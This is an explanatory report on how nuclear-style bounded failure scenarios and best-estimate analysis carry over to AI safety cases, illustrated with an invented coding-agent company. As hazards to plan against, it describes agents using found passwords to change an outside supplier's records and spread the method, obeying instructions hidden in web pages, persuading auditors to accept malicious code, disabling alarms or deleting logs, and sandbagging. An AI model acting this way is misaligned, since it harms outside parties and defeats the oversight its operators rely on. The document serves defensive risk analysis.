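# Bounded failure scenarios and best-estimate analysis in AI safety cases and incident planning

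## The two methods and where they come from

Safety analysts work out, before a system goes into use, how it could fail and how much harm the failure would do. A complicated system can fail in far more ways than anyone can study. One method is to choose a short list of serious failures and show, on deliberately unfavourable assumptions, that the system survives each of them. Another is to model what is likely to happen, as realistically as the data allow, and state how uncertain the result is. Both methods come from engineering, especially nuclear power, and since 2024 researchers and AI companies have been adapting them to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

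A hypothetical company wants to let an AI coding agent work on its internal software. (All figures in this example are also invented.) The agent reads code, writes changes, runs commands and can access some live systems. It could delete a production database, copy a password into a public repository, add a software library that an attacker has tampered with, or do something that nobody at the company has thought of. Before the agent goes live, somebody has to decide which of these failures to analyse, and how pessimistically. For example, the analysis could assume that the human reviewer catches most bad changes, which is probably true, or that the reviewer was tired and approved everything.

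AI companies already have to decide how pessimistic to be about their models. Coulton (2025) reported for Bloomberg that OpenAI was assuming that new models can pose a "high" risk. In August 2026, OpenAI required its strictest security safeguards for work involving its Astra models because they "may" have a critical level of cyber capability. As a result, a significant number of training and evaluation jobs stayed paused until the company could move them to better protected environments.

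### Safety cases and incident response plans

The results of such an analysis are used in two documents. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into objectives that the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope outside which the argument no longer holds. The burden of proof is on the developer, so the system counts as unsafe until somebody makes a convincing argument that it is safe. Typically the developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and a board or a regulator uses it to decide whether to go ahead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives nearly the same definition and calls the debate about safety cases for frontier AI "nascent".

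Buhl and colleagues illustrate the idea with an inability argument, the argument that a model is safe because it lacks a capability that the harm requires. The coding agent's developer might similarly argue that the agent cannot delete the production database because it has no access to it. A good reviewer then looks for defeaters, which are specific doubts that, if true, would undermine a claim in the case. An obvious defeater here is that an old database password is still in a configuration file that the agent can read.

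An incident response plan sets out in writing who does what when a system fails or causes harm, including who may switch the agent off, who restores the data and who tells the customers. The safety case supports a decision to go ahead, and the plan is used if the safety case is wrong or a knowingly accepted risk comes true. Both start from a scenario set, the limited list of failures that the developer chooses to analyse and plan for.

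### Deterministic and probabilistic analysis

Nuclear engineers have applied both methods to the same accident for about fifty years. In a water-cooled reactor, water flowing through the core carries heat away. If a large pipe breaks, the water escapes and the fuel heats up. This happens even after the chain reaction has stopped, because radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat. Emergency pumps must then add water quickly enough to save the fuel. The pipe break is the initiating event, the first thing to go wrong in a failure scenario.

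In deterministic safety analysis, the analyst assumes that the pipe has broken and that the worst single failure of a safety system happens at the same time, then calculates how hot the fuel gets. The result must not exceed a limit called the acceptance criterion, which might be a maximum fuel temperature. The safety margin is the distance between the calculated result and the level at which engineers expect harm or failure. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI safety organisation SaferAI, describes the outcome as binary, meaning that the plant either meets the criteria or does not.

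A large pipe break is a design basis accident, which means the designer must show that the plant can withstand it within fixed limits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes international safety standards for reactors, calls worse accidents design extension conditions. Designers must still consider these but may analyse them under less strict rules. The IAEA's guide *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (SSG-2, revised in 2019) covers both categories. It keeps large breaks among the design basis accidents because they represent a type of accident against which a reactor needs protection. A designer who wants to exclude one must first quantify how much it could add to the overall risk.

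So likelihood has some influence on a deterministic analysis. Engineers consider it when they classify a combination of events as a design basis accident or a design extension condition, but not when they later calculate the fuel temperature.

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often many accident sequences occur and how much harm they do. For a broken pipe, for example, the analyst asks how often such pipes break, whether the emergency pumps start, and, if they fail, whether anything else would prevent damage to the core. A branching diagram called an event tree shows the possible sequences. Another diagram, the fault tree, traces each safety system's failure back to the failures of its parts.

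Some invented round figures show the arithmetic. Suppose that a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 years of operation, and that emergency cooling, when such a break calls for it, fails once in 1,000 times. The sequence "large break, no cooling" then occurs once in 10 million years:

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

Now suppose that a small leak occurs once in 100 years and that cooling after a small leak fails only once in 10,000 times. A small leak followed by failed cooling would then happen once in a million years, ten times as often as the large-break accident. An analysis of the large break alone, however strict, would not have revealed this.

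A real assessment covers thousands of sequences. It produces a risk profile, such as a yearly frequency of core damage or a curve that relates the size of a harm to its frequency. Nuclear assessments have three levels, which cover, in order, damage to the core, the release of radioactive material, and the effects on people and the environment outside the plant. Somebody then has to judge whether the risk profile is tolerable, using a threshold that must come from outside the assessment.

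Touzet and colleagues date the large-scale use of the method to the 1975 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400). Its influence grew after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the kind of cascade of equipment failures and human errors that deterministic analysis had struggled to predict. Regulators still kept the deterministic requirements, and the industry now uses both methods.

### The four options in the IAEA guide

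In nuclear practice, a conservative analysis deliberately uses unfavourable assumptions, and a best-estimate analysis uses the most realistic models and inputs available. Deterministic analysts do both, often within a single calculation, so the difference between deterministic analysis and probabilistic assessment is not simply one of pessimism versus realism.

The IAEA lists four options for deterministic analysis. They differ in what the analyst assumes about the computer model that simulates the plant (nuclear engineers call it a "code"), which safety systems work when needed, and the starting conditions, such as the reactor's power when a pipe breaks.

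| Option | Computer model | Availability of safety systems | Starting conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative (option 1) | Deliberately pessimistic | Fewer work than expected | Unfavourable |
| Combined (option 2) | As realistic as possible | Fewer work than expected | Unfavourable |
| Best estimate plus uncertainty (option 3) | As realistic as possible | Fewer work than expected | Realistic, with some set at their worst |
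| Realistic (option 4) | As realistic as possible | As many work as expected | Realistic |

The conservative option dates from the early days of the field, when engineers understood the physics less well and compensated with pessimistic assumptions. These assumptions can hide something important about how an accident unfolds, and they can cancel each other out. An assumption can also be pessimistic in only some respects. For example, assuming that the coding agent is extremely capable is pessimistic about sabotage but optimistic about blunders. The IAEA no longer suggests this option for new work, except where scientific knowledge and experimental support are limited.

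In the combined option, the analyst simulates the plant as realistically as possible but uses unfavourable starting conditions and assumes that safety equipment is unavailable. This works only if people already know how inaccurate the computer model can be. The analyst also has to rerun the calculation with different inputs to check that the values chosen as unfavourable really are. The IAEA describes the combined option as common for design basis accidents.

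Best estimate plus uncertainty also relaxes the starting conditions, because the quantities involved are very unlikely to all be at their worst values at once. With these more realistic inputs, the analyst must identify the uncertainties, quantify them and combine them statistically before comparing the result with the limit. Despite the method's name, the analyst usually still makes conservative assumptions about which safety systems are available. The IAEA classes the method as conservative overall, though less so than the combined option, and reports that it is accepted for some design basis accidents.

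Only the realistic option uses best estimates throughout, and it does not quantify the uncertainties. Engineers use it to check how control systems handle ordinary disturbances and, generally, to analyze design extension conditions. They therefore analyze the most severe accidents more leniently than design basis accidents.

In practice, analysts tend to use realistic values where data are plentiful and conservative ones where data are scarce, so much real work falls between the combined option and best estimate plus uncertainty. "Option 4" had a different meaning in the 2009 edition of the guide, where it referred to an attempt to derive the availability of safety systems from probabilities. A 2014 paper by Milorad Dusic and colleagues, published in a journal of the American Nuclear Society, still described that version as a research option.

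### Choice of scenarios and realism of analysis

Every option in the table starts from an accident that somebody has already chosen. Choosing which scenarios to analyse is separate from deciding how realistically to analyse each one, so nuclear engineers often apply best estimate plus uncertainty to a bounded list.

In the coding agent example, suppose the company lists only one failure, the deletion of a production database, and sets a limit of two days' lost work. A conservative analyst assumes that the agent issues the command, that the reviewer approves it unread, and that the latest backup is a full day old. The company would lose a day's work, which is within the limit, so the system passes. A best-estimate analyst looks up how often reviewers stop such commands and how old the backups usually are, and estimates a smaller loss with a range around it. Neither calculation includes the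 tampered library, because making the assumptions more realistic or more pessimistic doesn't add failures to the list.

The company might analyse only the deletion of its largest database and let that stand for every kind of data loss. That deletion is then the bounding scenario, the one that analysts take to be at least as bad as every other scenario in a group of similar ones. If the company has judged this correctly, the analysis covers the whole group, but it still does not cover failures outside the group.

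People compile a long list of sequences largely to find out which ones contribute most to the risk. They can also use pessimistic inputs for such a list, but these tend to overstate some likelihoods more than others, which makes the ranking unreliable.

People who contrast the two methods can therefore be arguing about different things. Some are comparing a short list of failures with an attempt at a complete one. Others are comparing unfavourable assumptions with realistic ones, or a pass-or-fail verdict with a profile of frequencies and harms. Touzet and colleagues combine all three contrasts by describing deterministic analysis as bounded, pessimistic and binary, and probabilistic analysis as broad, realistic and graded. Their description fits the typical case of each method, but it doesn't fit best estimate plus uncertainty, which is bounded and ends in a verdict but uses largely realistic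 inputs.

The same paper also contrasts safety cases with risk models. A risk model is a causal chain from a source of danger to a harm, with a likelihood and a severity attached. Its builder looks for ways harm could occur, while the writer of a safety case looks for enough evidence to argue credibly that the system is safe. Touzet and colleagues want risk models to inform safety cases. They warn against using a safety case in place of a risk model, because a persuasive argument can hide failures that nobody examined.

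How a developer should answer a critic depends on which contrast the critic has in mind. If the critic says a failure was left out, the objection is to the list of failures, and the developer cannot answer it by pointing out how pessimistic the assumptions were.

### How the vocabulary reached AI

Safety cases emerged in sectors such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where assurance had meant following fixed design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not push developers to assess their own systems' safety comprehensively. In 2024 academics, governments and AI companies took up the idea of safety cases for frontier models, and that October Buhl and colleagues published a paper explaining how they might work.

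Their sketch mixes the two methods. It defines unacceptable risk probabilistically, as a probability of at least one in 10 million per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The supporting argument, however, rests on capability limits set with the help of experts and on pass-or-fail tests showing that the model stays below them. The hard part is inferring from those test results that the yearly probability is below the threshold. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and do not claim that it would be sufficient.

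In a December 2025 SaferAI paper, Touzet and colleagues brought the explicit pairing of deterministic and probabilistic analysis to AI. They compared five industries and argued that AI needs both, with deterministic guarantees against the most severe harms. They also conceded that nobody can yet give such guarantees for current AI systems.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw nuclear lessons for AI and noted the frequent objection that the two fields are too different. She replies that a precedent can supply concepts even where the policy does not transfer, and that finding out why it does not transfer is also useful. Much of that literature concerns weapons and treaties. For safety analysis, two differences between AI systems and reactors matter most.

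One difference from reactor analysis is that AI developers have no validated physical model of the system. Reactor engineers could move away from the fully conservative option because decades of experiments had improved their computer models and provided data to check the results against. Nobody has equations that predict what a coding agent will do with an unfamiliar instruction. Developers train a model on data rather than designing its internal workings part by part, so a "best estimate" of its behaviour has to come from tests, incident records and expert judgement. The IAEA still allows the conservative option where knowledge is limited, but using it requires understanding the system well enough to know which assumptions are unfavourable, and with AI that is sometimes unclear.

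The other difference is that the system changes with each release. A reactor's operator periodically reviews the list of initiating events, but the plant stays largely the same over its lifetime. An AI developer may replace the model within months, and can change what it can do without retraining by connecting it to new tools. Buhl and colleagues deal with this by including a buffer in their sketch that allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software. Once a system has used up the buffer, the developer must prepare a new safety case. Touzet and colleagues ask for risk models that developers update continually. If the company measures how often reviewers catch the coding agent's bad changes, the figure applies only to the version it tested, and the next version may write bad changes that look more convincing.

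## Choosing the failure scenarios

Nuclear analysts build a scenario set in a fairly fixed order. They decide what belongs to the plant, list the events that could start an accident, group the events that would unfold in similar ways, pick a bounding scenario for each group, and set aside whatever is too unlikely to matter. An AI developer can follow the same steps, though several are harder with AI.

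The coding agent's company, which is invented along with all its figures, develops its own AI models and runs 1,000 copies of the agent on internal work. All the copies' outgoing internet connections pass through a gateway that allows only an approved list of sites, mostly documentation, public software libraries and a few suppliers.

### Drawing the boundary

A boundary around the model alone leaves out much of what can go wrong, such as the gateway failing or an engineer carelessly approving a site. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) studied a similar arrangement, an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. He drew the boundary around the whole company, including its engineers, monitoring software and human auditors, and left only the internet outside.

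Developers have little guidance on this step. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that frontier AI systems often combine parts from several suppliers, and that there is no standard way to list these dependencies or say who is responsible for each connection. Failures at the connections are therefore easy to overlook. In the example, the company puts the gateway, the code repository, the reviewers and the security team inside the boundary. It leaves the approved websites outside but includes the agents' connections to them.

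The company must also decide which stages of the system's life to cover. The IAEA asks analysts to consider every mode of normal operation, including refuelling and maintenance. A shut-down reactor can still be dangerous because its operators may have disabled automatic systems, switched off instruments or opened the containment, the sealed structure that keeps radioactive material in. Analysts must also consider areas outside the core, such as the pool where the plant stores used fuel.

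For an AI developer, testing can resemble a maintenance shutdown. Engineers may switch off a model's refusals to find out what it can do, sometimes before connecting the monitoring that the finished product will have. The company therefore covers training, testing, internal use and release to customers. An agent could break into somebody else's computer at any of these stages, but a customer can misuse it only after release.

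For sites with several reactors, the IAEA also asks whether a single cause could start accidents in all of them at once. This question applies to the 1,000 agents too, because they are copies of one model and an instruction that misleads one may well mislead the rest.

### Listing initiating events

The list of initiating events should cover every foreseeable event that could have serious consequences or that happens with significant frequency. The IAEA includes equipment failures (such as equipment starting when it shouldn't), operator errors such as a wrongly set limit, and failures caused by hazards such as fires and earthquakes.

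When analysts consider an earthquake, they work out what the shaking would break and treat that damage, such as a broken pipe, as the initiating event, rather than the earthquake itself. This distinction is useful for AI, where people tend to name broad causes like "misalignment" or commercial pressure. These may explain why something goes wrong, but analysts need a concrete event, such as an agent logging in to a server it wasn't authorised to use, before they can trace what follows.

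An event includes everything it directly causes. If a section of the plant's electrical supply fails, the analyst assumes all the equipment on that section has lost power. Similarly, if the coding company's login service starts approving every request, the analyst has to assume every tool that relies on it is open.

The IAEA recommends compiling the list systematically. One method it names is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a process to identify possible deviations, then asks what could cause each one and what would follow. Analysts also consult operating records, the results of probabilistic assessments, and the lists for similar plants. When they borrow a list, they have to check that they are not copying its known deficiencies.

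AI developers have been less systematic, at least in public. Mylius found that their 2025 safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle severe risks, mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting but described no systematic method for finding hazards. Researchers have proposed several such methods.

### Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for accidents that come from poor control, including accidents in which no component breaks. The aviation and car industries already use it. The analyst first lists the losses the people involved want to avoid, and then the hazards, which in STPA are states of the system that would lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. The analyst then draws a diagram showing which people or components give commands to which others, and what feedback they get back.

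The analyst then takes each command in the diagram and asks how it could become unsafe:

- What if nobody gives the command?
- What if giving it causes harm?
- What if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order?
- What if it lasts too long or stops too soon?

Only after this does the analyst ask why any of these things would happen. The answers are called loss scenarios.

Mylius listed six losses for his hypothetical AI company, from stolen intellectual property to damaged reputation. He took 18 hazards from an assumed threat model and analyzed one of them, in which the agent sends sensitive data out of the company. One command in his diagram was the security team's order to shut the agent down. The team might never give the order, give it when nothing had leaked, give it too late, or keep the agent switched off for longer than necessary.

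For the late shutdown, he worked out a scenario in which the team notices the attempted leak but delays because the company wants to finish urgent research. All the equipment works, but the security staff have no authority to overrule the research leadership, and they wrongly believe that extra monitoring will prevent a leak while the agent finishes its task. In another scenario, the agent persuades a human auditor that a malicious piece of code is trustworthy. This requires both a way for the agent to communicate with the auditor and an auditor who can be persuaded, so an analyst who examined the software and the staff separately could miss the combination.

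Mylius concluded that STPA identified technical, human, organisational and operational causes that an existing safety argument for the same setup had not made explicit. The comparison is somewhat biased towards STPA, since the people who wrote that argument had not tried to be exhaustive. He also analysed only one threat to a hypothetical system, and developed four unsafe commands as illustrations. He accepts that other systematic methods might have reached similar results. The study provides good reason to try STPA at an AI company, but it doesn't establish how much more the method finds.

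Mylius cites some practical evidence from ordinary software: in a pilot at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service. According to Google, doing the analysis at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

The coding company can ask the same questions about its gateway, which is meant to block unapproved connections. The gateway might let an unapproved connection through, block a security update that an agent needs, block a connection only after the data has left, or lift a block before anyone has investigated. The company can then examine each of these possible failures.

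STPA is qualitative and produces no likelihoods, so an analyst deciding which of a hundred loss scenarios to address first can rank them by the severity of the loss, but not by how often they would occur. The results also depend on the diagram. If the company forgets to draw a supplier's shared login, the analyst will not ask about it.

### Fault trees

A fault tree starts from a harm the analyst already has in mind and works backwards to its possible causes. Suppose the harm is an agent changing data on an outside company's system without permission. For this to happen, the agent must attempt it, it must have a route to the system, and nobody must stop it in time. Each condition branches into the ways it could come about. For example, the route might be an approved site that passes requests on, a mistake in the gateway's settings, or a test machine that somebody connected directly to the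 internet.

The tree is useful for showing how several small failures combine and where protections share a weakness. If the alarm and the gateway run on the same server, that server appears under both of their branches, even though the company had thought of them as separate protections.

But the branch "the agent attempts it" is much harder to fill in. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues explain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) that an engineer can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers and combine their failure rates, but nobody can yet divide a neural network this way. An AI system may also find a route to its goal that is not on the tree. The method also starts from a harm, so it cannot reveal a type of harm that the analyst never considered.

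### Aspect-oriented hazard analysis

Wisakanto and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment begin with the characteristics of the AI system. In their aspect-oriented hazard analysis, they sort these characteristics, or "aspects", into four categories. Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning. Domain knowledge is the subject matter it can draw on, such as computer security. Affordances are the inputs, tools and surroundings that let it act, such as internet access. Impact domains are what would eventually be harmed, including individuals, society and the natural environment. The assessor works down through narrower levels of each category to reach specific hazards.

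The assessor then examines the aspects in several ways:

- In bottleneck analysis, the assessor raises one aspect to the highest level that is plausible for the system, holds the others fixed, and asks what new harm becomes possible. For the coding agents, this could mean keeping their skills as they are and imagining much wider internet access.
- In competence–incompetence analysis, the assessor looks for harm from things the system does well and from things it does badly. An agent might skilfully break into a server, or it might delete files on one because it confused it with a test machine.
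- In aspect interaction analysis, the assessor takes aspects in pairs and asks whether they create a danger together that neither creates alone. Knowledge of security flaws matters more in an agent that can also send commands to live systems.

The method is likely to find misuse and wider social harms that an analysis of a single company's controls would not include, but it examines hazards in less depth. Wisakanto and colleagues say they prefer a mediocre answer to the right question over an excellent answer to the wrong one. They do not claim to list every hazard. The lowest-level entries are illustrations that assessors must supplement for their own system, and combinations of three or more aspects quickly become too numerous to check one by one.

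A long, tidy classification can also look more complete than it is. Ziosi and colleagues repeat a warning about this from Koessler and Schuett, who still recommend classifications to reduce blind spots.

### Incident records

Analysts can draw scenarios from records of past incidents, including some that would have sounded far-fetched if proposed in a workshop. Wisakanto and colleagues use such records to add to their classification, and the IAEA expects nuclear analysts to use operating experience from their own plant and similar ones.

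The AI records are a poor guide to how often failures happen. Ziosi and colleagues discuss two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and note that many such databases depend on voluntary reports. The recorded events may be those that attracted the most attention, which aren't necessarily the most common or serious. Records also cannot contain failures that only a more capable system could produce. The coding company would benefit from keeping its own log of near misses, such as blocked connections, because nobody outside the company would report them.

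These methods miss different things, so there is a good case for using more than one. The aspect analysis can suggest kinds of harm, a fault tree can trace each harm back to its causes, and STPA can show how the company's own staff and procedures might fail to intervene. The company can then check the finished list against incident records, and any recorded incident that fits nowhere on the list shows that it is incomplete.

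### Grouping events and choosing bounding scenarios

By now the list may have hundreds of entries. The IAEA groups events that threaten the plant in a similar way and need similar equipment to bring it back to a safe state. For example, the group "loss of main feedwater" (the water that the plant turns into steam) includes one main feedwater pump stopping, all of them stopping, and a feedwater pipe breaking at a point that operators can seal off. The analyst studies one representative sequence for the group.

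The coding company's list might include these events:

- An agent probes an outside server for weaknesses while looking for documentation.
- An agent uses a password that it found in old code to log in to a supplier's system.
- An agent uploads a faulty package to a public software library.
- An agent obeys an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a web page, and sends requests to a third company.

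These events have different causes, but they can reasonably form one group because each involves the gateway, the control of passwords, the monitoring and the security team's ability to stop the agents, and the possible victim is always somebody outside the company. The hidden instruction is a borderline case, because an attacker whose first attempt fails can study the failure and try again. If the company would have to respond differently for that reason, the event needs its own group.

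The next step is to choose the bounding scenario, but the worst case for one acceptance criterion may not be the worst for another. Nuclear analysts therefore study a loss of coolant separately for core cooling, containment pressure and the release of radioactive material. Among outside-system events, the case with the most victims is probably many agents acting at once, while the hardest to detect may be a single agent that logs in slowly and quietly with a valid password.

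The IAEA lets analysts create one bounding scenario for a whole group of events by combining several of them or exaggerating their consequences. The analysis must then confirm that the scenario covers the group. For example, another of the company's groups is damage to its own systems. A faulty change that spreads to every machine affects far more people than the deletion of one database, but engineers can often reverse a change, and they cannot always recover deleted data. Neither event therefore covers the other, but a faulty change that spreads to every machine and also deletes data would cover both.

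Without a validated simulation to show which scenario in a group is worst, the coding company has to explain its choice in writing. It also has to test other scenarios in the group where it can, and change the bounding scenario if one of them turns out to be worse.

### Cut-offs and the record of exclusions

Some events are so rare that including them would waste effort. The IAEA gives examples of the frequency bands that some countries use for new reactors:

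| Category | Frequency per year |
|---|---|
| Anticipated operational occurrences (disturbances that operators should expect) | More than 1 in 100 |
| Design basis accidents: infrequent faults | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Design basis accidents: limiting faults | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 |

Analysts assign each group of events the frequency of its most frequent member, so they cannot make a group look rare by naming it after an unusual event. Probabilistic analysis helps them place events in frequency bands.

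Some accidents rarer than the one-in-a-million cut-off stay on the list because of the type of risk they represent, as large pipe breaks do. The IAEA lets the lower limit depend on each reactor's safety targets. It does not accept a low estimated frequency as sufficient reason to leave the containment unprotected against a melting core.

An AI developer that wants to use frequency bands must be careful about the unit. Suppose that each of the 1,000 agents completes 20 tasks a day on 250 days a year (invented figures again):

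1,000 × 20 × 250 = 5,000,000 tasks a year

Even a failure that happens once in a million tasks would occur about five times a year at this company. In nuclear terms, it would be an anticipated occurrence. To get below one failure in a million years, the agents would have to fail less than once in five trillion tasks, and no practical amount of testing could demonstrate that.

For this reason, a cut-off by credibility is often more workable for AI. The analyst asks whether a plausible chain of steps leads from the event to serious harm, given the system's abilities and access. This is a looser standard, and people can abuse it by calling anything inconvenient implausible. A rule from nuclear safety offers some protection against this abuse. The IAEA treats certain severe accidents as "practically eliminated" only if they are physically impossible or if analysts can say with a high level of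 confidence that they are extremely unlikely. Analysts then don't need to calculate the consequences, but they do have to show that the accident meets one of these conditions. Under such a rule, they could exclude an agent logging in to a supplier's system if its machine has no network connection of any kind, but not merely because the agent has instructions not to log in.

The IAEA is similarly strict about brief operating modes. Analysts may leave out events in a mode that lasts a negligibly short time only if a quantitative assessment shows that the events add negligibly to the risk, and they should still consider whether to prevent or limit them. At the coding company, engineers restart the gateway for ten minutes a month, which is long enough for a serious failure if 1,000 agents keep working with open internet access during that time.

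Companies should record excluded events in writing. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that the register of identified risks include the scope, assumptions, methods used and a history of changes. For each excluded event, the company can add the reason for excluding it and the circumstances in which to reconsider. One entry might read: "Agent rents computing power from an outside provider. Excluded because agents have no means of payment. Reconsider if any agent receives a purchasing account." Without the last sentence, someone who sets up a purchasing account a year later would have no reason to revisit the safety analysis.

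### Scenario sets in developers' frameworks

AI developers already work with limited lists of disasters, although they seldom call them scenario sets. Their frameworks name a few areas of severe risk and set capability thresholds in those areas, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. Mylius describes these thresholds as tripwires, chosen because a plausible threat could do very great damage. So developers select scenarios mainly by severity and credibility, whereas nuclear engineers would also use frequency.

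Anthropic (2026) describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP) as a voluntary framework for mitigating catastrophic risks. The 2025 version included thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for AI that carries out AI research. Version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, provides for Risk Reports, with rules on external review, and for a Frontier Safety Roadmap. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, analysts at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, thought that the reports and the roadmap would make the company more transparent, but noted that both still rely largely on self-reporting.

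The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks risks in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "high" threshold if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the "critical" threshold if it could open up new ones. OpenAI is unusually explicit about how it selects these risks. Each must be plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with what was possible before, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Requiring measurability is odd from a nuclear point of view, since a danger that nobody can measure yet may still be real. OpenAI keeps a separate group of research categories for risks that do not meet all the criteria, including "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests.

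Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 sets "critical capability levels" for misuse (for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), the acceleration of AI research, and models that might undermine human control. The company identifies the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and sets each level at the minimum ability a model would need to follow one. This method is close to fault tree analysis, which also reasons backward from a harm to its causes.

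The three companies' lists overlap heavily. All of them include severe misuse and the automation of AI research, and none has a separate category for ordinary accidents at work, such as a bad software update. Ziosi and colleagues argue more generally that many frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and cover its tools, settings and surroundings less systematically. For example, two companies could run the same coding model, one behind a gateway and the other with open internet access. The model would be on the same side of every capability threshold at both, but the risk of an agent harming an outside system would be quite different.

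An analyst also has to add detail to a threshold to turn it into a scenario. "High cyber capability" describes a model, but the analyst still needs to know who uses it, against what target and past which defences. Ziosi and colleagues observe that some frameworks link thresholds to general descriptions of harm, but they think safeguards are harder to justify when they aren't tied to a concrete sequence of events.

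The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) goes further in this respect. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models. Signatories must always consider four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also follow a structured process to find other risks that considers a model's capabilities, tendencies, affordances and context of use. They must develop scenarios for each risk they identify, but the Code asks only for an "appropriate" number and level of detail, so a developer could write a single vague scenario for each risk unless a regulator objects. The Code has no equivalent to the nuclear safety requirement to show that one scenario covers the rest of its group.

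### Five scenarios for the coding agents

The invented company lists possible failure scenarios, groups them, and cuts the list to five bounding scenarios. Some resemble entries in the published frameworks, and others come from the company's own circumstances.

| Scenario | Similar events that it covers | Why the company keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model | Leaks of code or training data | The company cannot get a copied model back |
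| An agent acts on an outside system without authorisation | Probing servers, using found passwords, uploading packages | The victims never agreed to the risk |
| An agent makes a damaging change to safety tooling | Disabled alarms, deleted logs, weakened tests | Other failures become harder to notice |
| A user obtains serious help with a cyberattack | Advice, working attack code, help with choosing targets | The harm could be severe and widespread |
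| A faulty change reaches every machine and deletes data | Database deletions, tampered software libraries, failed updates | It is the likeliest of the five |

The company treats these as separate scenarios, but one can lead to another. For instance, damaged safety tooling could hide the theft of the weights. If a combination looks credible, the company has to add it to a bounding scenario or give it its own entry.

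The outside-system scenario needs the most careful definition, because it depends on the behaviour of the agents as well as on ordinary security. In the company's version, an agent in internal use is trying to fix a program that exchanges data with a supplier. It finds a working password for the supplier's system in an old configuration file. The supplier's address is on the approved list, so the gateway lets the connection through. The agent logs in without authorisation and starts changing the supplier's records to make its program run. It saves a note about the method in the shared repository, where other agents find it and do the same.

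The initiating event is the first unauthorised login. Everything before it is treated as a cause, and the company can try to remove causes by deleting old passwords and shortening the approved list. After the login, the outcome depends on whether the monitoring raises an alarm, how quickly someone on the security team responds, and whether that person can stop all 1,000 agents or only the one that caused the alarm.

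## Testing a system against pessimistic assumptions

In a conservative analysis, the analyst has to set the acceptance criterion first, because an analyst who already knew the result could choose a limit that the plant happens to meet. The analyst then chooses the unfavourable starting conditions and the worst single failure, and calculates what happens.

### Acceptance criteria and margins

The IAEA's top-level limits are on radiation doses, because people who live near a nuclear plant care about how much radiation could reach them. In a design basis accident, a member of the public beyond the plant's immediate vicinity should typically receive no more than a few millisieverts, roughly what natural sources deliver in a year or two. The next level consists of technical limits on the barriers that hold radioactive material in, such as a maximum fuel temperature or containment pressure. Both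 kinds of limit are generally stricter for events that happen more often.

A technical limit often stands in for something that engineers cannot easily measure. For example, the US rule on loss-of-coolant accidents limits the temperature of the cladding, the long, thin metal tubes that hold a reactor's ceramic fuel pellets. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, the calculated cladding temperature must not exceed 2,200°F (about 1,204°C). According to the *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis* (2026), regulators developed this limit as a surrogate for keeping the core in a shape that water can still cool. The rule also limits oxidation to 17 percent of the cladding's thickness, and hydrogen to 1 percent of the amount that would form if nearly all the cladding reacted with the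 water.

The safety margin has two parts. Engineers set the limit below the level at which they expect the barrier to fail, and the calculated result should fall below that limit. They also check for what the IAEA calls cliff edge effects, in which a small change in one input abruptly puts the plant in a much worse state. A gap of 50 degrees between the result and the limit is not enough if uncertainty in the inputs could move the result by 60 degrees and the barrier fails just above the limit.

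### Unfavourable conditions and the single failure

The analyst assumes that the accident starts with the reactor's power, temperature and stored heat at the worst values expected over the plant's lifetime. The combination has to be physically possible, so the analyst does not have to pair a value that is worst only when fuel is new with one that is worst only when it is old.

The analyst assumes that the plant's ordinary control systems operate only if they would make the accident worse. Safety systems are assumed to work, but only to the minimum standard the rules require. If the rules allow one part of a safety system to be out of service for repairs, the analyst assumes that it is. The analyst also assumes that operators take a deliberately long time to diagnose the problem and act. The IAEA's examples are 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere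 in the plant.

The analyst also applies the single failure criterion by assuming that one component of the safety systems fails, in addition to the initiating event and everything that event breaks. The analyst must pick the component whose failure makes the chosen limit hardest to meet. A plant with a single emergency pump cannot pass, because the analyst would assume that the pump fails. The designer therefore needs a second pump, and a third if one may be out for maintenance during operation.

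The single failure criterion is based on the number of failures, not how likely they are. It is a good way to find a system that depends on one part, but a designer who only counts pumps may not notice that two of them share a power cable and can fail together. Analysts therefore consider such common causes separately. They do not have to apply the criterion to design extension conditions without serious fuel damage.

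### The loss-of-coolant rule and Appendix K

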